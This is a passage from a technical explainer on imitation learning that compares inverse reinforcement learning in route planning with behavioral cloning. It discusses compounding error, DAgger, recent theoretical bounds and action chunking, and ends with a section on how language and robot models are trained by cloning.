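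"Imitation" meant different things in the slot-machine and navigation studies. Imitators in the slot-machine study repeated the player's most common recent choice, whereas the imitation model in the navigation study matched actions to situations, as a cloned policy does. The tasks also differed in how much copying could help. Ibs and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to imitate, because the imitation model performed worse than goal inference in both grids.

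Of the 19 routes that the imitation model explained better, 16 came from trials with more than seven kinds of terrain. The sample of routes and people is too small to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the slot-machine result. Five demonstrations may not be enough to work out that many unknown costs, so people may find it easier to look for a similar square and do what the demonstrator did there.

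## Route planners that learn what drivers want

A computer with enough demonstrations can estimate far more unknown costs than the people in Ibs and colleagues' experiment could, and this has worked best in route planning. Besides reaching their destination, drivers care about time, hills, turns and bad surfaces, but nobody has written down how much each of these matters to them. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites a study in which 102 drivers took the route that a commercial route planner rated fastest on only 35 percent of their trips.

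Ziebart's team tried to learn those proportions from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving, which the researchers divided into about 13,000 trips on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They published the method separately in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008).

### What a mile of side street costs

The method describes each route $\zeta$ by a list of feature totals, $f_\zeta$, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features. The reward for a route is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, where $\theta$ holds one weight for each feature. The task is to find these weights.

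A good model should use each feature as much as the drivers do. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should average the same totals over the same starting points and destinations. Many models could do this, including an absurd one that avoids the interstate on every trip but one, and then drives round and round on it for 136 miles. Ziebart and colleagues choose the model with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over routes as evenly as the totals allow. They maximize

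$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the drivers' average for each feature. To solve this, give each feature's constraint a multiplier in $\theta$ and the last constraint a multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

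where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)$ over all routes. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. The same formula gave the probability of the detour in the kitchen.

The best weights are those that make the recorded trips most likely. The log probability of a trip is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta - \log Z(\theta)$, and its average over all trips has the gradient

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta.$$

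This is the drivers' average minus the model's. Learning raises the weight of any feature the model uses less than the drivers do and lowers the weight of any it uses more, until the two averages match.

Suppose drivers choose between two routes, and 80 percent of them pick the one that is 5 minutes faster and has 4 fewer turns. The model's features are minutes saved and turns saved. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 50 percent, for an average saving of 2.5 minutes and 2 turns. The drivers save 4 minutes and 3.2 turns on average, and the gradient is the difference, 1.5 for minutes and 1.2 for turns. Adding a tenth of the gradient to the weights makes them 0.15 and 0.12, which raises the better route's probability to 77 percent. A few more steps bring it to 80 percent.

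Baker's model of the circle in the maze assigned probabilities to one move at a time, which can give odd results on a road network. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, a model that chooses turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, whereas a maximum entropy model gives each a third. The difference was small on the taxi data. The turn-by-turn model matched 77.7 percent of the distance drivers covered, and the maximum entropy model matched 78.8 percent. Always predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 percent.

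### A destination nobody has driven to

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* compares its learned reward with cloning. For the cloning method, the researchers built a table of which way drivers had turned at each intersection, with separate entries for different destination areas, and used it to predict the most probable route. The paper's version of the learned reward also used traffic reports, the time of day and a separate weight for each road segment.

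| Method | Route distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Table of past turns | 62% | 30% |
| Fastest route | 73% | 44% |
| Learned reward | 83% | 61% |

The table of turns became less accurate as it included more detail about the driver's destination. It predicted 85.8 percent of single turns correctly when it ignored the destination, but only 59.3 percent when the map was divided into four million destination cells, not far above the 46.4 percent expected from guessing. With so many cells, few earlier trips, and often none, had passed through the same intersection on the way to the same cell. The learned reward predicted 91 percent of turns correctly without the traffic and time information, and 93 percent with it.

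A reward transfers to a new destination because its weights apply to roads, and a mile of side street carries the same penalty wherever the driver is heading. The planner keeps the weights and searches for the best route to the new place. It can handle a closed road the same way, by removing the road from the map and searching again.

However, the cloned rule in this comparison was only a table. It did not use speed limits or road types, so it could not generalize from familiar intersections to similar new ones. The researchers did not test a neural network that took the destination and the surrounding roads as inputs, which might have done much better.

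### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the approach to roads worldwide. Their network had 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million trips by people navigating with the app. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route, which for cars averaged about 100 road segments.

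Barnes and colleagues' main baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it matched 42.8 percent of car trips exactly, while the learned reward matched 49.6 percent, a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested only in a smaller set of cities, the gain was 24.1 percent.

| Planner | Car routes matched exactly | Two-wheeler routes matched exactly |
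|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for every link in the network | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Adjusting individual roads separately helped much more than making better use of road features. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was always open and drivers went through. The learner corrected the error by giving that road a large bonus. It had no information about the gate, just as the path copier in the kitchen had no information about the loose board.

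A bonus of this kind partly reflects where people drive rather than what they want. The planner can still use it for any trip that might pass through the gate, whatever the destination, but not for gates on other roads. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward for each region of the world, and each was less accurate in other regions. Some of the drivers were presumably also following the app's own directions, so the learner may have treated routes the app chose as routes the drivers preferred.

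Stored as a simple table, a reward needs one entry for each turn in the road network, while a policy needs one for each combination of turn and destination. With about 360 million turns and 200 million destinations, the policy would need some 70 quadrillion entries. A neural network could compress this table, but the app would have to run it at every step of every requested route. If it learns a reward instead, Google can calculate the value for each road once, store it, and use a fast search program to find routes. The experiment is strong evidence that learned rewards beat hand-tuned ones in route planning, but it does not show by how much they beat cloning, because the researchers did not compare their planner with a cloned one.

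### The price of planning while learning

Every step of learning requires the model's average for each feature, and the model cannot supply it without planning routes under the current weights. Listing all the routes is impossible, because their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination instead. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking turn $a$ from road $s$, and $s'$ is the road it leads to, then the total weight of all routes from $s$ to the destination is

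$$Z(s) = \sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a)\big)\, Z(s'), \qquad Z(\text{destination}) = 1.$$

The probability of each turn is its share of this sum. A second pass, forwards from the starting point, adds up the expected use of each road under the model. The learner has to repeat both passes for each new destination and whenever the weights change. Behavioral cloning needs neither pass because it only compares predicted turns with recorded ones.

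The sum can also become infinite. Suppose every junction offers three roads onward, each with a cost of $c$. There are $3^n$ routes of $n$ segments, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so their combined weight is $3^n e^{-cn}$. This shrinks as $n$ grows only if $c$ is greater than $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If $c$ is smaller, the long routes together outweigh the short ones, and the model predicts that drivers will circle forever. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when their learned costs came close to zero.

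Training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors. It would have taken longer without shortcuts. Simplifying the road graph made training 2.7 times as fast. Another shortcut is to consider all possible routes for the first ten steps and then assume the driver takes the best route from there. This method trained 70 percent faster than full maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate, though chance could explain the difference in accuracy. Considering only the best route from the start takes even less computation, but with the most flexible reward it matched 46.8 percent of car routes, compared with 50.3 percent for the ten-step method.

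Route planning is also an unusually easy case because the learner has a complete map and knows exactly where each turn leads. A robot learning to fold towels has no such map and would have to build a simulator or practice with real towels every time its estimate of the reward changed.

### Time or turns?

The drivers in the two-route example may care about time, turns or both. Their 80 percent preference means that the better route has a reward advantage of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so any weights that satisfy

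$$5\,\theta_{\text{minutes}} + 4\,\theta_{\text{turns}} = 1.39$$

fit equally well. They differ when the drivers get a new choice, in which one route is 5 minutes faster but has 4 more turns.

| What drivers care about | Weight per minute saved | Weight per turn saved | Take the faster route, 4 fewer turns | Take the faster route, 4 more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only time | 0.28 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
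| Only turns | 0 | 0.35 | 80% | 20% |
| Both equally in this choice | 0.14 | 0.17 | 80% | 50% |

Time and turns are confounded here, like the sink and the window, so data from more drivers facing the original choice would not separate them. The maximum entropy principle does not separate them either, because it fixes the route probabilities, which are the same under all three explanations. A learning program will still return an answer. If it starts with weights of zero and follows the gradient, it will predict that 58 percent of drivers take the faster route in the new choice. If someone enters the time in seconds instead of minutes, the same program will predict 80 percent.

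Watching drivers make the new choice would determine both weights. If 60 percent take the faster route, then $5\,\theta_{\text{minutes}} - 4\,\theta_{\text{turns}} = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The two equations give weights of about 0.18 per minute and 0.12 per turn, so avoiding a turn is worth about 41 seconds.

Researchers have known about this ambiguity from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behavior outscores the alternatives by the widest margin, but called this a heuristic.

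Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, we can assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to each place $s$ and add $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 3 north of a river and 0 south of it, a driver gains 3 by crossing north and loses 3 by crossing south. Every route from a southern home to a northern office gains 3 in total, however often it crosses, so the best route stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such additions, now called reward shaping, never change which policy is best. They also proved that rescaling the reward is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

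Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a demonstrator who chooses with some randomness. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\lambda$ the amount of randomness, and $\gamma$ the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Where actions have certain outcomes, one can pick any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

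$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')$$

will produce exactly the observed behavior. A network of Pittsburgh's size has about 900,000 possible turns from 300,000 road segments. The probabilities at each segment must sum to 1, so even perfect knowledge of the drivers' behavior supplies only 600,000 independent facts about 900,000 rewards.

If every $v(s)$ is zero, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. A driver with this reward wants to drive exactly as observed, like the demonstrator in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioral cloning. So inferring a reward does not by itself make a learner generalize better than a clone. The taxi model generalized because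 it described every road with the same short list of features.

### Watching in more than one place

As with the moved sink, a second environment can reveal the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that it determines the reward, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences there. Two demonstrators with the same reward can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Both methods separate what an action is worth now from what it leads to later. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two environments suffice and extends it to three. If the learner can design the environments itself, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that it needs only a small number of them, which grows logarithmically.

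Researchers cannot redesign Pittsburgh's roads for an experiment, but trips to different destinations provide some of the same information. The faster route may have fewer turns on the way to one place and more on the way to another. Each comparison between two routes gives one equation like those above, so finding 22 weights requires at least 22 independent comparisons. Thousands of taxi trips should supply plenty. Features that occur together throughout the city will still be hard to separate. If every wide road in Pittsburgh is also fast, the learner cannot tell whether drivers prefer width or speed, and a wrong guess will not matter until a route includes a wide road with a low speed limit.

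Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a learned reward's error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Ziebart's is. Earlier results guaranteed only a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the new rate, cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times. Researchers had already proved a rate of $1/n$ for cloning, so inferring a reward no longer looks worse by this measure.

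The new guarantee does not resolve the choice between time and turns, because it measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behavior in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An error that swaps time for turns does not affect behavior there, so it counts as zero.

### A reward that gives no directions

A learned reward can be highest at the goal and still be of little use for training a new policy. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had a simulated point move to the center of a square. Four demonstrations, one from each corner, formed an X. Methods based on maximum entropy learned rewards that were high along the X and uniformly low everywhere else. A new policy trained from starting positions off the X usually ended far from the center, because the reward there didn't indicate which way to go. With three times as much training, the policy did reach the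 center using the reward from one of these methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

The taxi model had two advantages over these learners. Its features applied to every road, including roads no taxi had taken, whereas the point's reward was a neural network that could assign any value to any position. The taxi planner also searched the map exactly, so it would find the destination even if nothing on the way indicated progress, while the point had to find the center by trial and error.

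Szot and colleagues' alternative, BC-IRL, trains a policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to be informative in places the demonstrator never visited.

Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given point. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20-centimeter sides, and the tests used larger cubes.

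| Side of the test cube | Test cube's volume covered by the training cube | New policy, AIRL reward | New policy, BC-IRL reward | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 51% | 96% | 100% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 13% | 94% | 100% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 5% | 34% | 76% | 35% |

In the 40-centimeter cube, policies trained on either reward did far better than the cloned policy. In the largest cube, the policy trained on the AIRL reward succeeded no more often than the cloned one. The comparison favors the rewards because the robot used them to train a new policy in the test setting, while the cloned policy had no further practice. But a cloned policy would need a separate signal of success to learn from such practice, and a learned reward already provides one.

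### Closures, tolls and other people's cars

Maximum entropy methods have spread beyond taxis. A later version that handles chance events properly is the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Transport economists had meanwhile developed recursive logit, a model in which a traveler chooses one road after another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, this model uses the same backward calculation as Ziebart's method.

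In their review, Tran and colleagues find good evidence that learned rewards work for planning on large networks and can take account of changing conditions, but much less evidence that they transfer from one road network to another or predict what happens after a real intervention. This is a serious gap because transfer is the main practical reason for learning a reward. They warn that a reward can reproduce today's traffic and still mispredict the effect of a toll or a closure. The effect of a toll is especially hard to predict if no driver in the data had to pay one, because the trips then contain no information about how drivers weigh money against time.

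Drivers also slow each other down. If a planner learns that people like a quiet street and sends thousands of them down it, the street will become busy. Predicting this requires a model of traffic as well as a model of what each driver wants.

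## A cloned driver whose small errors grow

A cloned policy learns only what the demonstrator did in the places the demonstrator went. A small mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it is more likely to make another. A taxi planner that takes a wrong turn can search the map again from its new position, but a cloned policy has no map or goal to plan with. Engineers call this problem *compounding error*, and it is the best-known theoretical objection to behavioral cloning. The earliest attempts to train a self-driving van had to deal with it.

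### Teaching a van to drive

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. It drove 400 meters through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a human driver instead, and warned that it would then need examples of getting back to the center of the road as well as accurate driving.

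Pomerleau carried out this plan in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). The network's input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its 30 output units stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove, the network learned to produce a hill of activity centered on the person's steering direction. To drive by itself, it steered towards the center of the hill it produced.

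A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do near the edge, where the network was bound to drift eventually. Pomerleau made 14 extra images from each camera image by shifting it sideways in steps of 25 centimeters, up to 1.75 meters either way, so that the van appeared to be off center. For each one, he adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement.

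A second problem was that the network would lose its ability to take curves during long straight stretches. To prevent this, he kept a varied pool of 200 images. Each batch of 15 new images replaced ten that the network already handled well and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20, the van's top speed. It could also drive on parts of the road that it hadn't been trained on.

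The paper includes no test without the shifted images, so it doesn't show how much they helped. The adjusted steering directions for these images came from Pomerleau rather than the driver. He knew that the van should return to the driver's line and roughly how to get it there, and he built that part of the goal into the training data, much as someone does by including "put the held object in the sink" in a robot's list of actions. He could do this because a sideways shift is easy to simulate. It would be much harder to simulate how a half-folded towel would look after a robot dropped one corner, and then to work out what the robot should do next.

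### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose a cloned policy has a 0.1 percent chance of making an error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of making no errors is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. The harm from an error depends on whether the policy can correct it. The table gives the average number of steps lost per run, where a lost step is one the policy spends off course.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no error | Steps lost if nothing can repair an error | Steps lost if each error costs ten steps | Steps lost if the policy repairs each error at once |
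|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | About 1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 82% | 18.8 | About 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | About 10 | 1 |

Without repair, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss. A longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first error, and that error ruins more steps. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error per step and $H$ is the horizon, the average loss is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$ as long as errors are rare. By 1,000 steps the loss grows more slowly, because it can't exceed the number of steps in the task.

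Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, with at most 1 available per step. Let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the clone. If the clone departs from the demonstrator's action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the demonstrator meets, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

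For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, this limit is 1,000, so the clone might earn nothing. The limit is a worst case, but nobody can improve the formula in general, because in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the horizon. $\varepsilon$ measures the clone's errors only in situations the demonstrator encountered, so it does not measure how the clone behaves after a mistake.

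### Letting the learner drive

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect the missing examples. They called it DAgger, for dataset aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task with this policy, mistakes included.
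3. The demonstrator looks at the situations the learner reached and gives the action they would have taken in each.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The learner and the demonstrator repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end the program keeps whichever policy did best in a separate test.

The learner thus gets examples from the places its own mistakes take it. How much this helps depends on *recoverability*, which measures how much harm one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the average total reward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the demonstrator does everything from then on. The recoverability parameter is

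$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a)\big].$$

A small $\mu$ means that the demonstrator can recover from any single mistake while losing little. After enough rounds, DAgger's shortfall is at most about $\mu\varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the situations collected during training. If every error sets the driver back one step, $\mu$ is 1 and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the horizon $H$. If nobody can repair an error, such as steering a van into a ditch, an expert's steering advice doesn't help much afterwards. In that case $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and the shortfall can again grow with the square of the horizon.

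Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering. Training the cloned policy on more laps of ordinary demonstrations did not reduce how often it fell off, because most of the laps were alike. DAgger added one lap of training data per round. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

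In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. A Mario trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck and travelled about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 or so units per stage.

These tests show that the problem is real and that more good demonstrations may not fix it. But the learners were very simple. The kart's steering was a weighted sum of pixel values, which probably could not have reproduced the person's steering however many laps it trained on. DAgger also requires a demonstrator who is willing to label thousands of situations, and it requires letting the learner drive while it is still bad at it.

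### Longer recordings expose bad policies sooner

For more than a decade, many researchers took the squared horizon as a reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that this reason often doesn't hold for cloning with *log loss*, the usual method of maximizing the log probability of the recorded actions.

The old bound starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues asked instead how large the shortfall will be after $n$ demonstrations. Suppose the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of $|\Pi|$ possible policies, and the total reward for one attempt always lies between 0 and $R$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

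$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the clone falls short by at most 1.4 percent of $R$, with 95 percent confidence. The formula does not include the horizon, so the bound is the same whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the demonstrator on 0.1 percent of steps. A recording of 1,000 steps has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one disagreement. After ten such recordings, the chance that the candidate has matched every action is about 1 in 22,000. With ten recordings of 100 steps, it would be 37 percent. A longer task gives a bad policy more opportunities to fail, but it also gives the learner more evidence against that policy, and the two effects cancel.

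The proof therefore counts runs that contain a mistake, rather than individual mistakes. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the demonstrator have taken the same actions and reached the same states, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. The clone can lose at most $R$ on such a run, however badly it behaves afterwards.

The result depends on several assumptions:

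| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's | Some error per step is unavoidable, and its cost can grow with the horizon again |
| The policy uses the same parameters at every step | The learner has more to learn in a longer task, so the extra factor of $H$ returns |
| The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state | The shortfall shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$ |
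| The total reward stays within a fixed range | If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$ |

Log loss also matters in practice because it makes an imperfect fit to the demonstrations much less damaging. A learner that minimizes the number of mismatched actions does equally well if it fits the demonstrations perfectly, but even a slightly imperfect fit can bring back the extra factor of $H$.

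Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, no interactive method can do better for every set of policies. Their example has only two states, two actions and two possible policies, and any mistake affects just one step. Even so, when each step carries reward, any method, interactive or not, can fall short by an amount on the order of $H/n$. Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one, a state that the demonstrator never visits reveals which policy is right. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few attempts, but neither cloning nor DAgger does this.

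Foster and colleagues tested the theory with trained neural networks as demonstrators, on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking figure, and on the Atari game Beamrider. When they lengthened the tasks from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to match, the shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. On a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall rose with length. They attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complicated as the sequences got longer, and the size of the network's weights supports that explanation.

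These conditions favored cloning in two ways that are impossible with a human driver. Each learner had the same network design as its demonstrator, so the researchers knew it could represent the demonstrator's policy. They also made the Walker2d and Beamrider demonstrators act without randomness.

### Steering is not a choice from a list

A clone can exactly match the demonstrator's choice among Beamrider's nine actions. But a steering angle can take any value, so a clone will practically never match the demonstrator's angle exactly, even if it comes within a hundredth of a degree. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the count in the 2024 argument is then uninformative, because every run contains a disagreement from the first step. Rounding the angles to a list of options doesn't solve this, because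 the rounding errors can grow too.

They proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, much faster than the horizon squared. This can happen even in a *stable* system, where disturbances die away if no one touches the controls, and even if the demonstrator's steering also keeps the system stable.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The demonstrator only ever moves forwards and backwards, so the learner never sees how to correct a sideways deviation. Let $a$ be the strength of its response to one. With one of the construction's settings fixed at 0.2, a learner that copies the demonstrated forward motion will multiply any sideways deviation at each step by

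$$1.2 + a \ \text{ in the first system}, \qquad a - 0.95 \ \text{ in the second}.$$

The demonstrator knows which system it is in and cancels the deviation at once, using $a = -1.2$ in the first system and $a = 0.95$ in the second. Using either value in the wrong system more than doubles the deviation at every step. The safest compromise is $a = -0.125$, but the deviation still grows by 7.5 percent per step in both systems, so an error of one millimeter grows to 1.4 meters after 100 steps.

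Both systems would settle down if the learner left the controls alone. But the first settles only because its sideways and forward motion affect each other, and copying the demonstrated response breaks this link. In a simulation of a system like these, random commands kept the error smaller than any learned policy did. During training, the plain clone's error in use rose while its prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell, so an engineer who checked only the predictions would have thought it was improving.

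Inferring the demonstrator's goal does not by itself avoid the problem. The theorem covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning, provided that the resulting policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state. The learner lacks information about the system's dynamics. With that information, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. The taxi planner got this information from its map.

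More complex policies can avoid this growth in error. In the two-system example, a learner could choose at random between the demonstrator's two possible responses at each step, with equal odds. Each choice would have an even chance of removing the deviation. After ten steps, the chance that any deviation remained would be about one in a thousand, though it would then be about 2,100 times its original size. This may partly explain why *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the plain clone in the simulation.

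The theorem shows that every simple learner fails in some system, but not necessarily in most. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the shortfall didn't grow with the horizon. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if a system is unstable even when left alone, no method using only ordinary demonstrations can prevent the error from growing exponentially in the worst case.

### Looking less often

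In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explained why *action chunking*, a common technique in robotics, helps. A policy that uses it predicts several actions at once and carries them out before it looks at the situation again.

In a stable system, looking less often can make a robot more accurate. The errors grow because the clone keeps reacting wrongly to its own deviations. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the deviations have time to fade. Suppose each look leads the clone to triple a deviation, and deviations otherwise shrink by 10 percent per step. A clone that looks at every step multiplies the deviation by 2.7 each time. One that carries out chunks of 20 actions multiplies it by $3 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.36, per chunk.

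Zhang and colleagues proved that, with long enough chunks of actions in a stable system, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks don't have to be very long, but the robot has to carry them out before looking again. Predicting 20 actions but carrying out only the first does not prevent the error from growing exponentially. In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, even though the policy had complete information about the state each time it looked.

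Many robot arms count as stable because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards whatever position the policy outputs. But chunking prevents the robot from responding to anything unexpected, such as a cup slipping from its grip, until the chunk ends.

In an unstable system, deviations grow during the chunk, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's commands in some of the recordings. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, but the recording keeps the commands the demonstrator intended, including the corrections. The other recordings have to be free of noise, because otherwise every run the clone learned from would have drifted off the normal path. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger-style methods, and the demonstrator never had to watch the learner drive.

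### Would ALVINN still need its shifted images?

It probably would. ALVINN's steering was continuous, and its five hidden units could hardly represent everything a human driver does. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that learners too limited to represent the demonstrator's policy can also gain from interaction. A van also doesn't return to its lane by itself. If it points one degree away from the road's direction and the wheels stay straight, it will be about 1.7 meters off after 100 meters, so carrying out a long chunk of steering commands would be a bad idea.

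Growing errors are much less of a concern when a large enough network clones a Beamrider player, so it is reasonable to focus on collecting more games. For a robot arm with a good position controller, someone can first try predicting actions in chunks. The warning about growing errors still applies in full when the clone can't match the demonstrator's actions exactly and the machine doesn't correct small deviations by itself. More recordings of good driving will then make the initial errors smaller, but they may grow just as fast until someone shows the learner how to recover.

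## Why large models are still trained by cloning

Developers still train their largest models mainly by cloning, even though small errors can grow. Language models start by cloning what people have written. Robot models clone what people do with remote-controlled arms and, increasingly, learn from videos of people using their own hands. In both fields, developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and training makes rewarded behavior more likely.

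### From web pages to written answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, then a web page is a demonstration and pretraining is behavioral cloning of whoever wrote the page. The model learns to give each recorded token a high probability.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model clones written answers to a set of questions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this stage as imitation learning from an expert. For mathematics and programming, the demonstrations often include the expert's intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer.

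Reinforcement learning usually comes last. For code and formal proofs, a program can check the model's answers, so training can reward the answers that pass. For other questions, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and use it to score the first model's answers. This is also a way of inferring what people want, but from their judgments instead of their behavior.

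Cloning comes first partly because trial and error needs some successes to learn from. If a cloned model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, 100 attempts will produce about five good answers. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about $10^{47}$ attempts to produce one particular ten-token answer.

### From remote-controlled arms to human hands

To demonstrate a task to a robot, a person usually steers its arm by remote control (teleoperation) while a program records the camera images and commands. Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, which extend a model pretrained on images and text so that it maps camera images and an instruction to movements. One of these, $\pi_{0.5}$, adds a network called an action expert that generates the movements. Its developers pretrained the model on recordings from many robots, and users can fine-tune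 it on demonstrations of their own task.

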